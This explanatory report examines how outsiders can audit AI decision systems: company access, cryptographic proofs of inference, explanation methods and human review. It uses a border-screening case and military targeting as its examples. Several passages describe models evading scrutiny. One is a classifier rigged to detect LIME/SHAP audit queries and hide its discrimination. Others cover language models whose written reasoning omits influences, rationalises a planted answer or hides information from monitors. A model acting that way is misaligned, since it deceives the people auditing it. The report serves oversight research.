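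### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest level, they can rule out any deception by the company that would matter to their conclusions. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible.

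Later that year METR carried out an unusually deep assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This is a very different subject from a border refusal, but it shows what access a willing company gives. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the company between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and went through internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use AI models for the work for free. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not get unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

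METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and its stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. In return, METR had the right to reveal that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check METR's reasoning.

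Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal but had not yet made it twice as fast. This wording was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two, which METR could learn only because it had access to the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

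Earlier reviews had gone more smoothly. In October 2025, METR (2025) found that Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage by its models were justified on balance, and for a review in March 2026, METR (2026) received the next such report unredacted. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. This contrast doesn't show that the company is becoming more secretive, because the subjects differ too much and evidence about research speed is probably more useful to competitors than evidence about sabotage.

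All of this access was voluntary. In Bovens's terms, METR could ask questions and judge the answers, but it could not compel Anthropic to reply. Governments have more leverage when they are the customer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write auditing requirements into their purchasing rules, with especially strong requirements for fields such as health and defence. An agency that bought its border software on those terms could not later say that the supplier's contract prevented an audit.

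### Which model gave the answer?

Even after months of access, an auditor may not know whether the model they examined is the one users get. Providers have a commercial reason to substitute a smaller or compressed model, which costs less to run. *NanoZK* (2026) notes that only contracts currently deter them from doing so.

Researchers have built statistical tests that use a model's answers to try to detect whether the provider has switched models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) relies on the idea that when two sets of answers come from the same model, an answer from one set should be equally likely to land anywhere in a ranking of the other. Its experiments covered compressed, retrained and replaced models.

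Partial switching is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model, whose answers tend to be unlikely under the advertised model. Across 26 honest services, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider switched 10% of requests, the test detected the switch at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. These are good results for a method that uses only text, but an inspector who tested an honest provider every month at the 6.9% rate would wrongly accuse it almost once a year on average. The method also needs many answers, because no single answer can reveal a partial switch. The traveller has only one score, and statistics about other people's scores cannot show which model produced it.

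### Proving it without handing over the model

Cryptography can establish the origin of a single answer while keeping the model secret. Following the workflow that Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe, the border case would go like this:

1. Before the software goes into use, the company publishes the model's general design and a commitment to its weights. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the weights from it, and the company cannot later open it to reveal different ones.
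2. The agency sends the traveller's data to the model and receives the score of 87.
3. The company generates a proof that the committed weights, applied to that data, give 87.
4. The traveller's expert checks the proof against the commitment, the data and the score, without seeing the weights.

The third step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists three properties such a proof must have. An honest company can always convince an honest checker (completeness), a dishonest one cannot pass off a false statement (soundness), and the checker learns only that the statement is true (zero-knowledge). In practice, there is a tiny chance that a false statement will pass, which designers can make as small as they like.

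A checker can verify billions of calculations without repeating them. One example is a classic shortcut for checking matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation. Suppose the company claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. The checker picks a random list of numbers *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes much less work than multiplying *A* by *B*. If the arithmetic uses a finite number system with *q* values, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*q*, and *q* can be very large. The company has to fix *C* before it learns *r*, or it could tailor a false *C* to pass. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate checks of this kind and also hide the numbers.

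Gong and colleagues note that a provider can wait until someone selects an answer for audit, then generate the proof from stored or recomputed values. An agency could therefore produce a proof only when a traveller complains, as long as it had kept her data and the old weights and could repeat the original run exactly.

### What proofs cost now

The cost has fallen quickly. The table gives figures that the developers or later researchers have reported for systems that hide the weights:

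| System | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes for a proof of about 200 KB |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip; 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request |

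To compare systems fairly, *Sable* (2026) divides proving time by the number of parameters and tokens (words or parts of words). zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, and FlashProve takes 0.56, counting only active parameters. That makes FlashProve about 54 times faster, though part of the gain comes from a newer chip. *Sable*'s own system takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second on a model with 32 billion parameters, but it does not yet hide the weights.

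Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, developed with academic and industry researchers. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving takes about 72 times as much work per chip as ordinary use of the same model, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds. The commitment to the weights takes 39 minutes to compute and then covers roughly 16 million requests.

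An overhead of 72 times would make a popular chatbot too expensive to run, but an agency has far fewer outputs to prove. At FlashProve's speed, a single H100 could prove a million 1,024-token decisions in about 108 days, and the proofs would fill about 19 terabytes. If the agency proved only the decisions that people disputed, the cost would be tiny compared with the cost of running a border. Expense is therefore no longer a convincing reason to make security decisions without proofs.

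The remaining technical problems are harder to dismiss. FlashProve comes with no guarantee that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand. Its tests also used a model whose weights anyone can download, so a government supplier would have to adapt FlashProve to its own model and persuade outsiders that the adaptation was sound.

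The model that the proof covers also differs from the one that people use. Companies usually run models with floating-point numbers, which computers round as they go. Song (2026) explains in *FlashProve-Next* that systems such as FlashProve instead prove a version that uses whole numbers. The two versions can produce different outputs on long texts, or when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, and an honest provider then cannot prove the answer it gave. This could happen to a traveller whose score fell near the refusal threshold. An agency could avoid the problem by using the whole-number version for the real decision, if that version performed as well.

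Song's own system handles ordinary floating-point models by checking a random sample of their calculations. It needed about 450 seconds on a graphics chip to prove a response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. Lowering these limits to a tenth multiplies the work by about 6.6. Song designed the system to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, and he explicitly excludes small changes to the output. This leaves a serious gap for security decisions, because if a model writes a page of reasoning and then a score, someone could change the score from 37 to 87 and stay far below the limit.

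### Trusted hardware and sealed records

An approach that needs less computation uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering what is inside. The chip holds a secret key from its manufacturer. When a program starts in the protected area, the chip computes a fingerprint of the program and the model and signs the fingerprint with that key. This is called attestation, and anyone can verify the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

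*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to auditing. The company loads its model into the protected area and the auditor loads the tests. Neither sees the other's material, and the chip signs a statement linking the results to that model. If the agency later runs its software on similar hardware, an inspector can check that the model's fingerprint is the same. The model runs more or less normally, so this takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof.

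But everyone then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, as *Attestable Audits* acknowledges. Song adds that the method relies on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side effects such as timing. He also says it does not extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. Researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on these protected environments, including one called BadRAM that interferes with a computer's memory. Such attacks matter more when the suspect is a state agency, which has physical control of the machine and may have experts who can carry them out.

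*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a different method, in which devices on the network record what goes in and out of the computers. The operator commits to these records before knowing which ones an inspector will choose, and the inspector then has a random sample re-run at a site with no outside connection. The proposal includes zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature. A closed site might suit classified systems, because cleared inspectors could work there without the data leaving.

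Random sampling is likely to catch an operator that falsifies records often, but not one that does so rarely. If 10% of the records are false, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If one record in 100,000 is false, the chance is 0.03%. A traveller or a bereaved family disputing a record would therefore need an inspector with the power to select that record for checking.

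### A proven output can still be wrong

Suppose the border company produces a valid proof and the traveller's expert accepts it. The expert now knows that the committed model gave a score of 87 for the data in the proof. Gong and colleagues stress that such a proof ties an output to the committed weights but does not show that the model is good. A model that confuses people with similar names will still confuse them when the proof is valid.

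The data may also be false. Song says his system cannot guarantee that information from outside tools is true, and every proof of computation has the same limit. In Minab, a proof could have confirmed that Maven's software recommended the site based on the database entry, but the entry would still have listed a school as part of a military base. Systems such as *zkLLMPoT* (2026) aim to prove how a company trained a model, but a company can follow its stated procedure exactly and still use data full of mistakes.

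Proofs are most useful when combined with a deeper audit. An auditor with white-box access could test the committed model thoroughly and find, for example, that it gives unreliable scores to people with common names. The agency could reply that a different version had scored the traveller, and without a proof nobody outside could contradict it. A proof would show that the audited model was the one that produced her score, though the expert would still have to work out why it had given her an 87.

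## Can explanations show why a model decided as it did?

Developers offer several ways to explain why a model gave a particular result, such as the traveller's 87. How useful these explanations are depends on who receives them.

The traveller needs to know which facts counted against her, in enough detail to dispute any that are wrong. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss how an explanation can help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a different one in future. Before the officer confirms the refusal, he most needs to know what the score leaves out. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that COMPAS, the US tool for predicting reoffending, ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges have to consider that themselves, and many may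 not know that COMPAS leaves it out. An auditor has to find out whether an explanation matches what the model computed, because a false explanation can satisfy both the traveller and the officer.

### One score, several true explanations

Suppose the border software used a simple sum and put everyone with 80 points or more on a watchlist of people to refuse. The traveller's 87 might have come about like this:

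| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score for everyone | 30 |
| Name resembles one on a list of suspects | 25 |
| One-way ticket | 10 |
| Paid in cash | 8 |
| One-way ticket and cash together | 14 |
| Total | 87 |

Feature attribution divides a score among the facts behind it. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, need only black-box access. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, LIME makes up many cases similar to the real one, collects the model's outputs for them, and fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs. It looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

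Σ π(*x*′) × [*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′)]² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the real model and *x*′ stands for each made-up traveller in turn. The weight π(*x*′) is larger the more closely *x*′ resembles the real traveller, and the penalty Ω(*g*) grows with the number of facts that *g* uses. The weights in *g* are the explanation.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory that makes the shares add up to the difference between this score and an average one. For simplicity, this example replaces the average with the score of someone who has none of the three traits, which is 30, leaving 57 points to divide. SHAP adds the traits in every possible order and averages what each contributes. The one-way ticket adds 10 points if it comes before the cash payment and 24 if it comes after, so its share is 17. The same calculation gives the cash payment 15 points. The name match adds 25 in any order, so its share is 25.

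A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. The agency could truthfully tell the traveller that she would have scored 63 and boarded if she had held a return ticket, or that she would have scored 62 if her name had not resembled one on the list. A return ticket would have lowered her score by 24 points, more than the 17 points SHAP attributed to the ticket, because it would also have removed the extra points for combining a one-way ticket with cash.

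Neither statement shows that the score was justified. If the name on the list belongs to someone else, 25 of her points were added by mistake, but both counterfactuals are still true. They would also be true if one-way tickets had nothing to do with danger. To justify the score, the agency would have to show that its facts were right, that these traits predict danger, and that 80 points is a reasonable threshold for refusal. The agency can also choose which counterfactual to send. If it told her only about the ticket, she would learn how to avoid a refusal next time, but she wouldn't learn about the name match and so couldn't contest it if it was wrong.

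The officer might have found the same information more useful. The traveller bought a one-way ticket because she did not know how long her father would live. The database has no field for that reason, but an officer who saw how much the ticket had added to her score could have asked her why she bought it.

### Explanations of dishonest models

Real models are rarely this simple, so people usually have to trust the explanation without seeing the sum. Slack and colleagues tested what happens when the model's owner wants to deceive them. In their scenario, a company has a discriminatory model and knows that a regulator will examine it with LIME or SHAP. Both methods rely on made-up cases, which tend to look different from real ones. The company therefore trains a detector to tell them apart, and uses the discriminatory model for real cases and a harmless model based on an irrelevant feature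 for made-up ones.

One experiment used the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida and a model that predicted reoffending from race alone. The model was disguised with a detector that recognized an explanation tool's queries and passed them to a harmless model, which used an irrelevant feature instead of race. LIME then ranked the irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set. The disguise worked less well against SHAP, removing race from first place for 84% of defendants, or 67% when the harmless model used two irrelevant features. The version built to fool SHAP also changed the decisions for 9% of real defendants, while the version built to fool LIME changed none. An auditor with access to the code could look for the detector, but a regulator with only black-box access would see nothing suspicious in most of these explanations.

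Explanations can also mislead unintentionally. In 2016 ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS does not seem to follow a simple weighted sum, and that it may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. An approximation can therefore suggest that a model uses race when it does not, or fail to show that it uses race even when race is the only factor.

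### A language model's written reasoning

Language models can write out reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. A reviewing officer would find it much easier to follow than a list of the model's weights. But the same model generates the text, and it may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a model's written reasoning faithful if the answer really depends on its steps and no critical cause is missing. They also want the steps to be sound, though a model that reasons badly could describe its bad reasoning accurately. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning relied on it as a true account of the model's computation.

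Researchers usually test a model's explanations by planting a cause for its answer and checking whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete explanation would mention it. Chen and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint on two models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

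Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relationship to size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. A different method of classifying the same cases gave 82.6% overall. These percentages depend a good deal on the test, so they do not measure a fixed property of each model.

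When a hint influenced their answer, models acknowledged it 79.4% of the time if it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of the time if it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. Young did not test security files, but these often contain earlier flags and assessments, which may influence a model in a similar way, so it could repeat an old suspicion and write a new justification for it.

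Young also found keywords about the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one of OpenAI's models, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword search is crude, but with a gap this large, an agency that stores only final answers may be discarding the text more likely to reveal what influenced the model.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that this kind of test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A short text has to leave something out. When they gave models more computation, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. Some hints that the text never mentioned still influenced the answer through the written steps. This is a good reason not to call every omission a fabrication. But it would not help the traveller much, because she cannot contest a name match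 that the text leaves out, whatever the reason.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a test that does not use hints. It removed one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 leading models. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the sentences proved necessary for the answer. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, depended more on what they wrote. Barez and colleagues warn that such tests are hard to interpret, because a model may have several routes to the same answer and because a text with parts removed may be unlike anything the model would normally produce.

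### How faithful are current models?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether explanations help people in practice. They had 18 models judge cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain each judgement. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of mistakes that the explanation removes:

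(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, it has removed 30% of the mistakes. Across the 18 models, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the mistakes, so they did contain information. But 5–15% of them were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not take active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved into the men. Someone who read only the first explanation would have thought that sex played no part.

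These models are no longer the newest, and the evidence on their successors is mixed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and less likely to include incriminating information. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was also harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remained legible. Anthropic's internal tests still found unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models.

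Davies and Bearman distinguish three problems that need different tests. A model may settle on an answer and then justify it, reason internally while the written text only supports that process, or hide information in its choice of words. None of the three companies publishes results that cover all three problems. An agency that buys one of their models therefore cannot look up how far to trust the model's written reasoning, and would have to test it on the kinds of cases the agency handles.

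### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin proposes using interpretable models, whose workings people can follow directly, instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. She argues that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader cannot tell which those are.

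Her main example is a complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm found these rules by searching for the best balance between making few errors and using few rules. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Short rules also make clerical mistakes less likely. If staff enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

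A model that people can read may still be unfair. A young man with no record might object strongly to the first rule, but he could see what the rule was.

Rudin argues that simpler models need not be less accurate on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age and number of offences. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and being able to interpret the results helped her team find and correct errors in the data. She suggests that simple models can generally do well because limited data usually fit many different models about equally well, and a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one.

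Much of Rudin's evidence comes from her own projects, so it does not settle whether interpretable models perform as well as complex ones in border control. But a vendor who claims that a complex model is better would also struggle to show it, because the right answers are seldom on record. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing an opaque model should at least have to report how well interpretable ones perform. This is reasonable for a watchlist score built from a table of facts.

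Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images, where a single pixel means nothing. Saliency maps, a common kind of explanation, highlight the parts of a picture that affected the result. Rudin shows maps for one photograph of a dog that look nearly the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". She prefers networks that compare parts of a new image with typical parts of training images and add up the similarities. Such a network might identify a sparrow by its head, throat and feathers, and it bases its answer on these comparisons. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. A targeting analyst could use such a network to see which known barracks a building resembled, but a former barracks that is now a school might resemble them too.

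The objection about accuracy is much stronger for text. Barez and colleagues describe experimental language models with far fewer internal connections, which makes their workings easier to trace. But these models perform worse, and a version that matched an ordinary model would have to be so much larger that it is impractical today. An agency that needs a language model to read documents could still use it only to extract facts for an officer to check, and then calculate the score with a short set of rules.

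### Examining one past decision

If a language model made the judgement, researchers can sometimes trace a single answer through its internal computations. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a derivation, but its internal computations showed that it had started from the 4 and worked backwards to an intermediate value that fit.

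Such successes have not yet produced a dependable method. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. They gave an AI investigator a transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models in the main test. The tools often picked up both the relevant fact and the behaviour, but hardly ever showed that one caused the other. Similar tools have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, so these tools may be more useful for finding a hidden rule than for explaining an ordinary decision.

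Changing the input and rerunning the model worked better. Google's Gemma model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator replaced the names "max" and "min" in the code with "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about $1–2.

An inspector could test whether a detail in a traveller's file affected the model's recommendation by removing it and running the model again. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations for identical input, so the inspector would have to run each version of the file many times. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 27 of 30 runs with the original file, but in only 2 of 30 after the inspector removes a name match. That would be strong evidence that the match drives the recommendation, though it would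 not show exactly what happened in the original run. If the unchanged file led to refusal in only 3 of 30 runs, the original refusal was an unlikely result, which a court might also want to know.

These experiments require the original input, model version and settings. In the border case, the data and the old model are gone, so no inspector could carry out even a two-dollar investigation.

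## Does human review catch the system's mistakes?

The border officer who looked at the traveller's score for about a minute was supposed to be a safeguard. Many agencies rely on human review, in which a person with the power to reject a system's output checks it before or after it takes effect. Armed forces also promise human oversight. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Even if that is true, it doesn't show how many mistakes those people catch.

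### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can add little without independent information. The border officer saw a score and perhaps some of the facts behind it, but those facts came from the same files the model had used. If the files confused the traveller with a suspect, he would have had to ask for her date of birth and compare it with the suspect's, because rereading the files would not have revealed the mistake. At Minab, anyone who checked the target against the military's database would have found the same mistake.

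Reviewers need time to look for other evidence. In a letter to Congress about AI and lethal force, published by the advocacy group ARI, three signatories asked that operators have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Reviewers also need to know both their own field and the system's weaknesses. An officer who is excellent at spotting forged passports may not know that the model is unreliable for names with several spellings.

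*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* notes that the EU's AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to have competence, training and authority. But formal authority is not enough if overruling the system is risky for the overseer. If the officer lets a flagged traveller board and she later commits a crime, the score of 87 will make him look negligent. If he refuses a harmless traveller, probably nobody will ever prove him wrong. He therefore has a good reason to confirm the score even when he doubts it, unless the agency protects staff who reject a recommendation for sensible reasons.

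### A thousand targets in a day

US Central Command reportedly struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. A day has 86,400 seconds, so that is one target every 86 seconds. If *R* reviewers are on duty at all times and one of them checks each target, the average time available is 1.44 × *R* minutes:

| Reviewers on duty | Staff for two 12-hour shifts | Average time per target |
|---|---|---|
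| 1 | 2 | 1.4 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 40 | 29 minutes |
| 50 | 100 | 72 minutes |
| 84 | 168 | 2 hours |

These figures assume that reviewers take no breaks and do nothing else. If two people have to check each target, each has half as much time per target. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes militaries using AI to help choose targets and the kind of force, and to judge how much civilian harm to expect and whether it is acceptable. Reviewers therefore have several questions to answer. After confirming that a building is a barracks, for example, they still have to consider any civilians living nearby.

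Staff can examine fixed sites such as bases long before a war, which leaves much less to review on the first day. But the information may be out of date by the time of the strike, and targets that the system finds during the fighting get no early review. The pace in Iran did slow. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes. At that rate, five reviewers on duty at all times, each checking different targets, would have had about 21 minutes per target.

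Armies adopt these systems partly because the systems require fewer people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to perform about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000 support staff. Most of those 2,000 were surely not reviewers, but some would have had a chance to notice that something was wrong.

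The number of mistakes that get through depends on the number of targets *N*, the share *e* that are wrong, and the share *c* of wrong targets that reviewers catch. On average it is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*). For 1,000 targets:

| Wrong targets | Pass if reviewers catch 50% | Pass if they catch 80% | Pass if they catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 50 (5%) | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 100 (10%) | 50 | 20 | 5 |

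The bottom row corresponds to the error rate that the Israeli army reportedly found when it checked a sample of Lavender's identifications.

Reviewers catch some kinds of mistake much more easily than others. Suppose 10 targets are wrong, six because software misread an image and four because a database entry is old. Reviewers who trust the database might catch 80% of the first kind and none of the second, so about 5.2 mistakes get through. Adding a second, equally good reviewer who uses the same database lowers this only to about 4.2. If a single reviewer had up-to-date records and could catch 80% of both kinds, only two would get through. In this example, better records would help more than a second reviewer.

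### When people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an error in an automated decision aid and partly to a habit of relying on the automated settings.

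Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft with features partly or wholly hidden, and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each plane belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, participants then received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

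People with a moderate background in AI seem the most willing to defer to it. They had a 25% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised the chance of switching by only 1.7 percentage points.

The advice was often right, so switching was not always a mistake. The participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right with two possible answers, which is barely better than guessing, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to take advice. The experiment is therefore good evidence about who defers to AI, but weaker evidence about how often a competent reviewer would let a mistake through.

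Kahn and colleagues came closer to that question in May 2025, when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%. In the easier rounds, a careful person could see the correct answer. After adjusting for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated how often people followed the AI when it was wrong:

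| Group | Followed wrong AI advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 8.3% | 4.4–12.1% |
| Comparable civilians | 18.2% | 15.0–21.3% |

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, while the civilians switched at almost the same rate either way. This suggests that competence helps, but military training may not explain the difference, because West Point selects its students and the cadets took part three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar.

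Real reviewers could do worse than either group. The participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas the border officer saw the 87 first. The participants also had no superior waiting for them to approve a strike, and they lost nothing by disagreeing with the advice. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests of AI models reveal little about how people use them in hierarchical settings under pressure. It adds that many language models are optimised for user engagement, which can encourage people to defer to them. The models' output is also harder to check than a picture of a plane. A person can compare a wing with a guide in ten seconds, but can't verify a summary of 200 intelligence reports without reading many of them.

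Practice and explanations do not reliably help people catch a system's mistakes. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

More accurate software can make human review worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 literature review, which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose an agency cuts its system's error rate from 5% to 1%, and reviewers relax so much that they catch 40% of mistakes instead of 80%. The number of mistakes that get through per 1,000 decisions falls from 10 to 6, but it would have fallen to 2 if reviewers had still caught 80%.

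### When people reject good advice

Reviewers can also distrust a system that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure is probably too high. The 702 civilians each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in 45% of them, so there should have been about 1,580 rounds with AI advice. The paper bases its percentage on 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. People who kept a correct answer in those rounds would then count as having rejected the advice.

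The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that people also follow AI advice selectively. Its study of human oversight in hiring and lending, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), gave 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased, and were more likely to accept suggestions that fitted their own leanings.

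The Commission has described this result in different ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored" the advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow a biased system as a fair one. Both can be right. If each decision was a choice between two options, someone who ignored the AI would still agree with it about half the time, so 55% may reflect only a little influence. The fair AI reduced gender bias, but people's own biases still affected their decisions. A border officer who already distrusts people from one country might similarly accept high scores for them and question high scores for everyone else.

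Human review can add more mistakes than it prevents, because reviewers also reject correct recommendations. If a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, reviewers who catch 60% of its mistakes but reject 10% of its correct recommendations will prevent 30 mistakes and add 95. The total rises from 50 to 115. Whether review is still worthwhile depends on which mistakes are irreversible. A commander who wrongly rejects a military target can often strike it later, but nobody can undo a strike on a school, so avoiding 30 mistaken strikes may well justify 95 delays. The case for review is less clear at a border, where rejecting a correct flag might let someone dangerous board a plane.

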